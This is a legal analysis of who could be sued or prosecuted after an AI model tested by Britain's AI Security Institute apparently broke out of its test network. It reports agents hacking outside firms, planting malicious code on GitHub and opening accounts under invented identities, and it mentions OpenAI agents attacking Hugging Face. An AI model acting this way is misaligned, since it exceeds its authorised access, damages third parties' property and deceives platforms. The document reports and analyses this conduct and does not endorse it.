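Anthropic built Mythos 5 and let AISI run it without cyber filters. It is headquartered in San Francisco, so both victims could sue it in California without a dispute over sovereign immunity. They would have to show that Anthropic itself was careless. According to Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, Anthropic told three organisations on 27 July 2026 that its models had broken into their systems during the company's own tests. AISI's agents were still running that day. The victims would want to know when Anthropic first learned of those break-ins and whether it warned AISI.

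Anthropic would reply that AISI is an expert body that wanted an unfiltered model, chose to connect it to the internet and wrote its instructions. The company could add that governments cannot test what models can do if developers refuse this kind of access. Carelessness would probably be harder to prove against Anthropic than against AISI, unless Anthropic had known about the danger for some time and said nothing.

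Anthropic could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. But a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it or that someone else was more to blame. Anthropic would rely on all three arguments, so AB 316 might make little difference to the result.

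If the Texas firm proved that Anthropic was partly at fault, how much it could collect would depend on which state's law applied. Under California law, each wrongdoer is generally liable for all of the victim's economic losses, so the firm could recover AISI's share from Anthropic. Under Texas law, a defendant who bears half the responsibility or less normally pays only its own share. Courts in both states are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss in negligence cases, so the firm would again find it easier to claim for hardware than for files.

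Two laws that deal more directly with data would offer limited help. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims of hacking to sue and counts the cost of restoring data as a loss, but its main provisions require knowing or intentional conduct, and it excludes claims for negligent software design. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover damaged data, but they apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exclude data used for professional purposes. Either limit would rule out the freelancer's claim.

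### The platform's terms of service

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim in such incidents. GitHub confirmed, and AISI acknowledged, that some of the agents' actions in July broke GitHub's terms. But the claim would belong to GitHub. The firm and the freelancer would struggle to enforce any contract between GitHub and AISI because they were not parties to it.

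GitHub could get past sovereign immunity more easily than they could, because signing up for an online service is a commercial act even when a government does it. GitHub's main difficulty would be showing that AISI was bound by the terms of accounts its agent had opened under false names. California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises that software can form a contract even if no person reviews what it does. AISI could reply that it never authorised the agent to open those accounts.

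Even if GitHub won, it would mainly recover the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation for costs of that kind, and none of it was for the 1,400 users NSO's spyware had targeted.

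## Prosecuting the testers

A prosecutor usually has to find someone who knew that what they were doing was unauthorised, whereas a victim suing for negligence has to find someone who was careless. AISI's staff asked their agents to attack a simulated network, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted an attack on outsiders, so they probably committed no computer crime in Britain or the United States. They would be more likely to face criminal liability if they had watched the attack and let it continue, or if they repeated the test now.

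### Knowledge and recklessness in British law

The main British offences are in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The table also includes criminal damage, an older offence that does not require the accused to know that an act is unauthorised.

| Offence | What the defendant must know or intend about the act | Required attitude to the damage | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, unauthorised access | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised | None | 2 years |
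| Section 3, impairing a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness | 10 years |
| Section 3ZA, serious damage | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| Criminal Damage Act 1971 | No such requirement | Intention or recklessness | 10 years |

Recklessness has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The House of Lords held in *R v G* (2003) that a person is reckless only if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it, so someone who never thought of the risk is not reckless, however obvious it was.

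Even recklessness is not enough for section 1, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*. Although the intention need not be directed at any particular computer, AISI's testers meant their agents to break into only the computers on the cyber range, which AISI was entitled to attack. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) similarly concluded that the intention section 1 requires was apparently missing when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

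Section 3 looks more promising because "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", so a tester could commit the offence through an agent. But, as HSF Kramer pointed out, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the tester must still know that the act is unauthorised. Section 3ZA also requires that knowledge, along with serious damage, or a significant risk of it, to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or national security. The losses in the working example fall far short of that, though malicious code that disabled a hospital might cause serious enough damage.

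A tester could acquire the necessary knowledge partway through a test. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and done nothing once he knew about it. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July. If a tester had instead found the malicious code on GitHub and let the agent carry on to see what it would do, they would have been in a similar position to Miller. AISI has since introduced live monitoring, which makes attacks easier to stop but also makes it harder for staff to say that they did not know about them.

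Repeating the July test would also be legally riskier than running it the first time. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If each new run independently carried the same risk, 20 more would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one such action. Not all of those actions involve hacking, and a court might not extend *Woollin* to section 1, but an official who approved those runs with the same settings would find it much harder to deny intending what followed.

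Criminal damage fits a reckless tester best, but only for part of the harm. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. That excludes most of the losses in the working example, but perhaps not the machines that the code left beyond repair. The prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person at AISI was aware of a risk to other people's property. AISI has admitted that it once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, so somebody there had considered some kind of risk, and the approval records might show what kind. The 1971 Act has no special rule for damage abroad. In *R v Smith (Wallace Duncan) (No 4)* (2004), a fraud case, the Court of Appeal accepted that English courts can try a crime if a substantial part of it took place in England. The defence would dispute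 that this extends to a computer destroyed in Texas.

The guidance also suggests misconduct in public office as an alternative charge in some computer cases. This offence requires wilful neglect or misconduct serious enough to amount to an abuse of the public's trust. AISI was slow to reconsider internet access, but that seems well short of this standard. An official who hid warnings or deliberately ignored a ban on open access might meet it. In September 2025 ministers introduced a bill to replace this judge-made offence with statutory ones.

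Anthropic's position is different because it supplied the model. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a supplier gave a hacking tool to a closed list of vetted security professionals or posted it openly. Anthropic gave AISI an unfiltered model for testing, which is much closer to supplying vetted professionals. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that Anthropic believed a crime was likely if the testers were unlikely to commit one.

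Even when prosecutors have enough evidence, they must decide whether a case is in the public interest. The guidance lists factors including the damage done, whether the main purpose was financial gain, and whether the offender used a false identity. The agent invented several people, but no tester asked it to, and AISI made no money from the attack. The last two factors therefore weigh against prosecution unless the damage is severe.

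Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of a new offence of recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm. This would fit what AISI might have done wrong far better than existing offences do. But a negligence offence could make a researcher a criminal for an ordinary mistake in a prompt. Limiting the offence to recklessness would reduce that danger but would also excuse a tester who never considered the risk.

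### The Crown and its staff

British courts could try AISI's staff even if all the damage happened abroad. The Computer Misuse Act requires a "significant link" with the part of the United Kingdom where the trial takes place, and the defendant's presence there at the time of the conduct is enough. An attack on a computer in England is also a sufficient link for a trial there, so English courts would have territorial jurisdiction over NIST's testers in the reversed example. A British national working at AISI's San Francisco office could face trial in England if the conduct was also a crime in the United States.

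It is less clear that the Act applies to the government at all. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Crown Application* (2021), a guide for the lawyers who draft British legislation, explains that courts presume an Act does not apply to the Crown unless its wording shows that Parliament meant it to, or a very important purpose of the Act would otherwise fail. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court applied this rule and held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind government-run prisons. The Computer Misuse Act has no clause that binds the Crown, and its main purpose does not seem to fail if the Crown is exempt. A prosecutor therefore could not expect to convict AISI itself, which in any case is not a legal person.

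Staff might try to claim this protection too. According to the guide, a Crown employee acting in the course of their duties cannot be guilty under a statute that does not bind the Crown. The rule comes from *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), in which the driver of a government road locomotive escaped conviction for speeding. But the guide adds that employees are generally not acting in the course of their duties when they do something the general law prohibits. On that view, a tester who knowingly let an agent attack a stranger would lose the protection. Contractors have a weaker claim, because a contract with the Crown does not by itself exempt them from a statute.

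The government has behaved as if the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does apply to its staff. In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), campaigners argued that hacking by GCHQ had been criminal under section 3 before Parliament amended the Act in 2015. The government replied that ministers could authorise the hacking under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, and the tribunal agreed. GCHQ would hardly have needed that defence if Crown employees were outside the Act. Section 10 now expressly protects conduct that other legislation authorises. The tribunal did not decide whether the Crown is immune, but its ruling suggests that AISI's staff, who have no such authorisation, should not count on being exempt.

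### The planned defence for researchers

The Computer Misuse Act had no general defence for security research when the agents acted in July. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, had promised one in December 2025, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed a clause requiring ministers to review the need for a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The King's Speech in May announced that the government would amend the Act, and the Home Office said the change would be part of a National Security Bill.

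The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* gave details of the plans from people whom officials had briefed. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop when they found a weakness, without checking that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people held, could use the defence, and they would have to do the work themselves, without directing others to do it. The plans did not address AI agents. Computer Weekly reported that the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, wanted a broader defence based on the public interest.

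AISI's test would fall outside the narrow version, because its agents went far beyond scanning and no accredited person did the work. A public-interest defence might protect AISI's staff, but they would need it only if a prosecutor could first prove they knew about the attack. The Record's sources thought ministers mainly wanted to reduce the government's own legal exposure. They described meetings in which the government acknowledged the Act was constraining the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is further evidence that officials consider themselves bound by it. A defence to a criminal charge would not by itself stop a victim suing.

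### American law and the Morris worm

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar gap. One of its offences covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a company could be reckless if it removed a model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. That may well be reckless about damage, but the offence also requires intentional unauthorised access, which the argument does not establish. Another offence covers anyone who knowingly transmits harmful code, but only if they intend the damage.

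Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in security and had tried to stop the program from copying itself too often, but he misjudged the rate and machines across the country crashed. The federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. The trial judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

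The Morris case helps prosecutors when a program does more damage than its creator expected. It would not help them much against AISI, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while AISI told its agents to enter a network built for the purpose. *Bowen v Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limitation. A court in Georgia allowed a claim that a software update had damaged a car's system, but the carmaker had deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars.

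President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. This makes prosecution more likely for conduct that was already a crime. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, but an executive order cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute that Congress passed.

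Section 1030(f), the Act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, would not cover NIST's staff acting on their own. They might have a better argument if they were helping the National Security Agency with an authorised operation, but a routine evaluation that NIST designed and ran would not become an intelligence activity just because another agency gave advice. The exemption covers only agencies of the United States, its states and their local governments, so it does not protect AISI or GCHQ, and a British minister's authorisation would be no defence to the American charge.

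German law may come closest to covering a careless tester. Section 303a of the German Criminal Code punishes unlawfully deleting someone else's data with up to two years in prison, and German courts can try the offence if the data was in Germany. The offence requires intent, which German courts find if the person saw the result as a real possibility and accepted it. A person who saw the danger but trusted that nothing would happen is merely negligent. AISI's staff would say they trusted the agents to stay within the test. That defence would probably succeed for July, but it would be much weaker after the October study of Mythos 5.

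### Immunity from foreign prosecution

If prosecutors in Texas or Germany charged someone at AISI, Britain could claim that the person was immune. A serving president, prime minister or foreign minister is immune from foreign prosecution for everything they do, public or private. Ordinary officials have functional immunity, which covers only their official acts but continues after they leave the job. Running a test for AISI is plainly an official act, even though a court might classify it as a "private" act when deciding whether a victim can sue Britain.

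The International Law Commission provisionally adopted draft articles on officials' immunity from foreign prosecution in 2022. They would remove functional immunity for a short list of crimes that includes genocide and torture but not hacking. In 2016 Concepción Escobar Hernández, the expert leading the work, had proposed another exception for crimes that harm people or property in the prosecuting state while the official is there, but the Commission left it out. Its commentary does say that officials have no functional immunity for crimes such as murder, espionage and sabotage that violate another state's territorial sovereignty. The case of a tester in London whose agent accidentally destroyed files in Germany differs quite a bit from those examples, so the draft mostly favours AISI's staff. However, it is not a binding treaty, and governments disagree about how far it reflects existing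 law.

The closest precedent is the *Enrica Lexie* case. In 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen off the coast of Kerala, apparently believing they were pirates. India began to prosecute the marines for murder. In 2020 an international tribunal held by three votes to two that they were immune because they had acted as Italian officials, though Italy had to compensate India. If officials can be immune for killing people by mistake, staff at a government laboratory who accidentally cause a cyber-attack probably should be too.

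In 2014, however, a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in 2020 another indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya. The defendants have stayed out of reach and have not stood trial, but the United States clearly did not think that working for a government protected them. Those officers had allegedly attacked their targets on purpose, so the United States could treat AISI's staff differently without contradicting itself. It might well want to, since a British court could one day have to decide whether NIST's staff are immune.

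It is unclear whether the United States could charge AISI itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines a "person" to include a "governmental entity". In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi v United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not protect a state-owned bank from prosecution, but it left open whether older judge-made rules might protect it. The bank was a separate company, whereas AISI is part of the British state. No American prosecutor appears to have charged a foreign state itself.

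To try a tester who stayed in London, the United States would need Britain to extradite them. Under the Extradition Act 2003, the conduct generally has to be a crime in Britain as well, so a gap in the Computer Misuse Act would also protect the tester from extradition. After the McKinnon case, Parliament added a rule that lets a judge refuse extradition if much of the conduct took place in Britain and a trial abroad would not be in the interests of justice. The High Court used it in 2018 to block the extradition of Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government agencies. Prosecutors would also normally have to request any records they needed from London through mutual legal assistance. In practice, the main risk for a tester is being arrested while travelling to the country that brought the charge.

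### Official action against OpenAI and Anthropic

Private laboratories have no sovereign immunity, and authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have started to act against them using civil and regulatory powers, which generally do not require proof that anyone intended an attack. None of the three main actions could be brought against AISI in the same way, but two could uncover information about its test.

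California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California could allege much the same about AISI's open internet access, but it would face the same immunity as the Texas firm. When Missouri sued China over the Covid-19 pandemic, a federal appeals court applied the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and in 2024 allowed only a claim about hoarding protective equipment. The court treated the hoarding as commercial activity, but AISI was not trading in anything. California would also struggle to sue the American centre, because the federal government is immune unless Congress has agreed to the claim.

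The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce by "persons, partnerships, or corporations". In *California State Board of Optometry v FTC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under that law. The same reasoning would probably exclude AISI and the American centre. The FTC could still ask Anthropic what it told AISI about Mythos 5, but the agency generally keeps such material confidential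 during an investigation, so a victim might not see the answer.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). AISI can answer more simply that it is not the provider of Mythos 5, because it did not develop the model or put it on the market.

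Because Anthropic is the provider, a British test could come before the Commission indirectly. HSF Kramer notes that providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. If the German freelancer's losses met that standard and Mythos 5 was on the EU market, Anthropic might have to report what AISI's agent had done, and the Commission could ask the company for documents about it.

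If the AI Office itself had run the test, the Commission would be investigating its own staff. EU officials are immune from national courts for their official acts, even after they leave office. A German prosecutor would therefore first have to ask the Commission, the institution that ran the test, to waive that immunity. The Commission must agree unless the waiver would harm the EU's interests.

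## Obtaining evidence through mutual legal assistance

A prosecutor in Texas or Germany who wanted to know what AISI's staff expected their agents to do would need records from London, where foreign police have no power to collect them. The prosecutor would have to request them through mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another for evidence in a criminal case. The state that receives a request usually has little stake in the outcome, but here the British government would be deciding whether to hand over evidence against its own employees.

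### The steps of a request

The first step is to stop anyone deleting the data. Britain, Germany and the United States have all joined the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, known as the Budapest Convention. Article 29 lets one member ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. Once that request arrives, the data stays preserved until the other state decides whether to grant it. Every member has a 24-hour contact point, so this step can be quick. Police would normally give the preservation order to an internet company, but here they would have to give it to AISI, which would then be responsible for preserving evidence against its own staff.

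The prosecutor must also identify an offence. Many states help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality. The UK-US treaty has no such general condition, according to the State Department summary in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with the United Kingdom on Mutual Legal Assistance on Criminal Matters* (1995). But Britain can refuse to carry out a search if its own police could not have searched in a similar case. AISI's testers probably committed no computer crime under British law, so a request for a search could fail where a request for documents might succeed.

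Under Britain's Crime (International Co-operation) Act 2003, the home secretary can arrange for a court to take evidence, even if only documents are requested, only when there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence under the requesting state's law. Most of the possible offences depend on what the testers knew, and the prosecutor is requesting the very records that would show this. AISI's public admission that it was slow to reconsider internet access would help, but it suggests carelessness more than knowledge.

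An American request goes from the attorney general to the home secretary, or between officials acting for them, so a local prosecutor in Texas would need the Justice Department's help. A German request would also go to the Home Office. A British court can then summon witnesses or order someone to produce documents, and the Home Office sends the evidence abroad.

The victims have no control over this process. The UK-US treaty, as updated in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instrument as contemplated by Article 3(2) of the Agreement* (2009), gives private persons no right to obtain evidence. Prosecutors also need Britain's consent to use the evidence for most purposes outside the criminal case, unless it has already become public in that case. The Texas firm therefore could not count on getting the evidence from prosecutors for a lawsuit.

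Requests are slow. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention reported in 2014 that replies typically took six to 24 months. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. Germany may get a faster reply, because the trade agreement between Britain and the EU gives the receiving state 45 days to decide and another 90 to carry out the request. If the Texas firm waited for a criminal case to produce evidence, its two-year deadline for suing under Texas law could easily pass first.

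### Grounds for refusal

Article 27(4) of the Budapest Convention allows a state to refuse assistance if it considers the offence political or connected with a political offence, or if it thinks helping would be likely to prejudice its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". *Ordre public* roughly means a state's fundamental legal and public principles. These grounds apply only between states that have no other assistance treaty or arrangement, so they would not directly govern an American or German request to Britain. However, the 1959 European treaty that covers German requests contains very similar grounds, and a state can refuse to preserve data for the same two reasons.

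The UK-US treaty lets either country refuse a request that concerns a political offence, a purely military offence, or someone protected from trial by an earlier acquittal or conviction. None of these fits an accident at a civilian laboratory. Britain can also refuse if it believes helping would harm its security, sovereignty or another essential interest, or would go against an important public policy. According to the State Department summary, one such policy is opposing foreign jurisdiction that Britain considers extraterritorial and objectionable. Britain could point out that the testers never left London, but that would be awkward because its own Computer Misuse Act covers people abroad who attack computers in England.

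Security is the more plausible ground for refusal. The transcripts could show how to attack particular systems, and AISI's files may contain advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. But AISI has already published a detailed account of the incident and given outsiders access to the transcripts, so Britain would find it hard to argue that every page is too sensitive. Before refusing, Britain must consult the United States about whether Britain could help subject to conditions. A reasonable compromise would be to hand over the transcripts with the technical details of the attacks removed.

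Britain may not need any of these grounds to withhold AISI's records. Article 9 of the treaty requires each government to provide copies of its publicly available records, but only permits it to provide others. According to the State Department summary, it can provide these on the same terms as it would to its own police and courts. The 2003 Act is a further obstacle, because a British court taking evidence for a foreign prosecutor cannot compel anyone to give evidence in their capacity as a servant of the Crown. The court could order a private company's managers to produce the approval records, but because AISI is part of the government, ministers would in effect have to agree.

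A state whose request is refused has little recourse. In *Djibouti v France* (2008), France had refused to hand over a judicial file that contained intelligence documents. The International Court of Justice accepted that France could refuse on grounds of essential interests, but held that it had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons. Djibouti did not receive the file despite this ruling.

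In the reversed example, an American test harms a British firm, and a British prosecutor asks the United States for the records. American courts have been reluctant to add reasons to refuse such requests. A federal appeals court considered a Russian request for an American company's documents in a case about illegal crab fishing (Graber, 2011). The person under investigation argued that Russia's justice system was corrupt, but Courthouse News reported that the court rejected the argument because the US-Russia treaty listed only three grounds for refusal. That reasoning would help the British prosecutor obtain records from a private contractor, but it would not force the American government to release NIST's unpublished records.

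### The Belgacom investigation

Britain has reportedly refused such a request before. In June 2013 Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, traced a recurring fault in an email server to malware disguised as Microsoft software. The majority state-owned company complained to a federal prosecutor in July. According to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018), the investigation involved the federal police, the civilian and military intelligence services and a computer emergency response team. In late August the malware deleted itself from Belgacom's machines within minutes, but the investigators had already made copies.

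The copies led Belgian police to servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania. The police contacted the companies that rented out the servers, which supplied their customers' names, addresses and payment records. The customers supposedly lived in Germany and Denmark, but police there found no trace of them, and one address was a theatre. Some payments came from prepaid cards obtained anonymously in Kent and elsewhere. Informal cooperation had given the Belgians all this information within months, but the identities were false.

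In September 2013 *Der Spiegel* published documents showing that GCHQ had carried out the hack. The documents came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The prosecutors put them in their file but did not treat them as direct evidence, because they came from the press and were partly redacted. Investigators discussed asking Snowden to testify, but a senior prosecutor thought this would offend the United States, whose help Belgium needed against terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, declined to investigate a member state. Britain also declined to send GCHQ's director to a European Parliament hearing. Statewatch's *Belgacom downplays UK hacking allegations at EU hearing* quotes the British letter, which said that intelligence was each member state's sole responsibility.

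The investigators had also traced the malware to three internet addresses registered in Britain and asked who was behind them. The Home Office refused to help, replying that "this could jeopardise our sovereignty, security and public order", according to the South China Morning Post. Hope's *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* attributed the refusal to GCHQ itself. Both accounts rely on a confidential report by Belgian prosecutors that the newspaper *De Standaard* obtained in 2018. The prosecutors called the refusal highly exceptional between EU countries and warned of a diplomatic incident, as the technology magazine Computable also reported. The reply closely follows the wording of the essential-interests ground for refusing help in Europe's assistance treaties.

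The prosecutors concluded that they had too little evidence to charge any individual, and Computable reported that they would close the file. The affair cost Belgacom about €50 million, much of it spent on better security. Britain has never acknowledged the hack, and The Intercept's sources expected no compensation or apology.

A prosecutor investigating AISI would start in a much stronger position than the Belgians did, because AISI has said publicly that its agents were responsible. Britain would also find secrecy harder to justify for a research test than for a spying operation. But the Belgians failed because they could not connect the hack to particular people, and a case against AISI's staff could fail for a similar reason, since the prosecutor would still have to prove what individual testers knew.

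### The FBI's search of Russian computers

When another state will not help, investigators may be tempted to take the evidence themselves. In 2000 the FBI was pursuing two Russian hackers, Alexey Ivanov and Vasily Gorshkov, who had broken into American companies and tried to extort money from them. A federal prosecutor said the United States had asked Moscow for help several times and received no reply, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Calls FBI Agent an Illegal Hacker*. The FBI then set up Invita, a fake security company in Seattle, and offered the men jobs.

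They arrived in November 2000 and demonstrated their skills on a computer that secretly recorded every keystroke. Agents arrested them, used the recorded passwords to log in to their computers in Russia, and copied the data. The agents got a search warrant to read the data only after copying it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington said the Russian computers held details of more than 50,000 credit cards.

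Gorshkov asked the court to exclude this evidence, but the judge refused (Brunker, 2001, *Judge OKs FBI hack of Russian computers*). He held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a foreigner's computers abroad, that Russian law did not apply to the agents' actions, and that the agents had good reason to fear an accomplice would destroy the data. Gorshkov received three years in prison, and the FBI gave the two agents an award.

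Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) responded in August 2002 by charging one of the FBI agents, Michael Schuler, with unauthorised access to computer information, which carried up to five years in prison. It also sent a complaint to the US Justice Department. FSB sources described it as a way of asserting Russian sovereignty, according to The Register's *Russians accuse FBI agent of hacking* (2002). Schuler does not appear to have stood trial in Russia.

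An American court that followed the reasoning in Gorshkov's case might accept files that the FBI had copied from AISI's servers without permission. But the agent who copied them would have knowingly broken into a British government computer, so an offence under the Computer Misuse Act would fit the agent far better than it fits AISI's testers. The Budapest Convention would not help either, because Article 32 allows investigators to access data in another state without that state's approval only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it consents. It is hard to imagine Washington risking a quarrel with a close ally in this way over a loss of $250,000.

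### Newer treaties and agreements

Governments have tried to speed up access to electronic evidence mainly by making it easier to get data from companies. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) would let prosecutors ask a service provider in another member state directly for a customer's identity. It also creates faster procedures for emergencies in which someone's life or safety is in serious and imminent danger. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by the end of 2024 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. Even if it were in force, the protocol would be more useful for identifying the owner of a GitHub account than for obtaining AISI's logs, because AISI does not provide communication or storage services to customers.

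The UN Convention against Cybercrime is broader. It covers electronic evidence of serious crimes generally, so in principle a request could include a government's logs. But states can refuse on the familiar grounds of sovereignty, security and essential interests, and states that already have an assistance treaty with each other would normally keep using that treaty. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Britain signed there, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, which usually takes years.

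The UK-US data access agreement has been in force since October 2022, with an initial term of five years. It lets investigators in either country send orders directly to technology companies in the other, without going through the Home Office or the Justice Department. But it covers only private companies that serve the public, and American orders may not target British government bodies or people in Britain. A Texas prosecutor therefore could not use it to get AISI's logs from AISI or from a British company that stored them.

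If an American cloud company stored the logs, the prosecutor might be able to get them without relying on the agreement. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order such companies to produce data they control, even if it is on servers abroad. Britain would probably see an order for its government's files as a serious intrusion, so the Justice Department would likely ask London first.

### Informal routes

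Police can often get information from colleagues abroad in days, as the Belgians did. British police could confirm who worked on the test or whether they had opened their own investigation. But they would be asking about another part of the British government, and a court might require the prosecutor to obtain the same material again through a formal request.

Computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with cyber-attacks, also exchange information quickly. They could tell a victim how the malicious code worked and who else had installed it. But their purpose is to stop attacks, and they often forbid recipients to pass on the information they share. Britain's national team is part of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises AISI, so it may not seem independent to a foreign prosecutor.

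GitHub's records are more promising because the company has no obvious reason to protect AISI. GitHub may still have copies of the material removed from the site after the incident. American investigators can require it to keep existing records for 90 days, and can extend this once for another 90 days. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets a German prosecutor order online services operating in the EU to produce data, normally within ten days. American law could still prevent GitHub from giving a foreign government the contents of private messages without an American warrant.

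AISI could also volunteer its records, with ministers' approval. This would be the quickest route, but AISI would choose what to include unless governments had agreed on a procedure beforehand. Its August report replaced people's names with labels, which protects their privacy but makes the report less useful to a prosecutor who wants to interview them.

The outside reviews of the incident may have made the transcripts easier for American prosecutors to obtain, because Anthropic and METR are both in California. If either has its own copy, an American grand jury could subpoena it without asking Britain.

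### Evidence in the working example

The table assumes that federal prosecutors in Texas and prosecutors in Germany each open an investigation into the losses in the working example.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Route for Texas prosecutors | Route for German prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged machines and malicious code | The firm and the freelancer | The firm's consent | The freelancer's consent |
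| Account records and deleted messages | GitHub | US subpoena or warrant | EU order for account records, request to the US for private messages |
| Transcripts of the agents' runs | AISI, and possibly Anthropic and METR | US subpoena to Anthropic or METR, otherwise request to Britain | Request to the US or Britain |
| Security alerts and network logs | AISI | Request to Britain | Request to Britain |
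| Approval records and internal warnings | AISI and the Cabinet Office | Request to Britain | Request to Britain |
| Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre | The centre and AISI | Request to Britain, which would probably refuse | Request to Britain, which would probably refuse |
| Testimony about what the testers knew | AISI staff | Voluntary interview or testimony | Voluntary interview or testimony |

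Texas prosecutors could probably reconstruct what the agent did without help from Britain, while German prosecutors would need help mostly from the US government. But neither could easily find out what the testers knew, because the approval records and internal warnings are in London and the witnesses work for the British government, which would receive the request for assistance.

A tester could agree to testify in Texas. Under the UK-US treaty, American officials can promise not to detain a witness for anything that happened before the trip. That protection ends 15 days after the officials say the witness is no longer needed, or as soon as the witness leaves and voluntarily returns. A tester with nothing to hide might accept, but a possible suspect would have good reason to stay in London.

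## Bringing a claim between governments

A victim who loses in court, or cannot afford to sue, can ask their own government to claim against Britain. Governments make such claims directly to each other, so Britain's immunity from suit in foreign courts does not block them. But the victim's government can decline to make a claim, and if it does make one, it has to show that Britain broke an international duty, which is harder than showing that AISI was careless.

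### Whether the agent's acts are Britain's

The basic rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, whatever their function. AISI is part of a government department, so what its staff do counts as Britain's conduct. The Commission's commentary explains that international law treats a state as a single unit, so Germany or the United States would not need to work out which department was in charge of AISI in late July.

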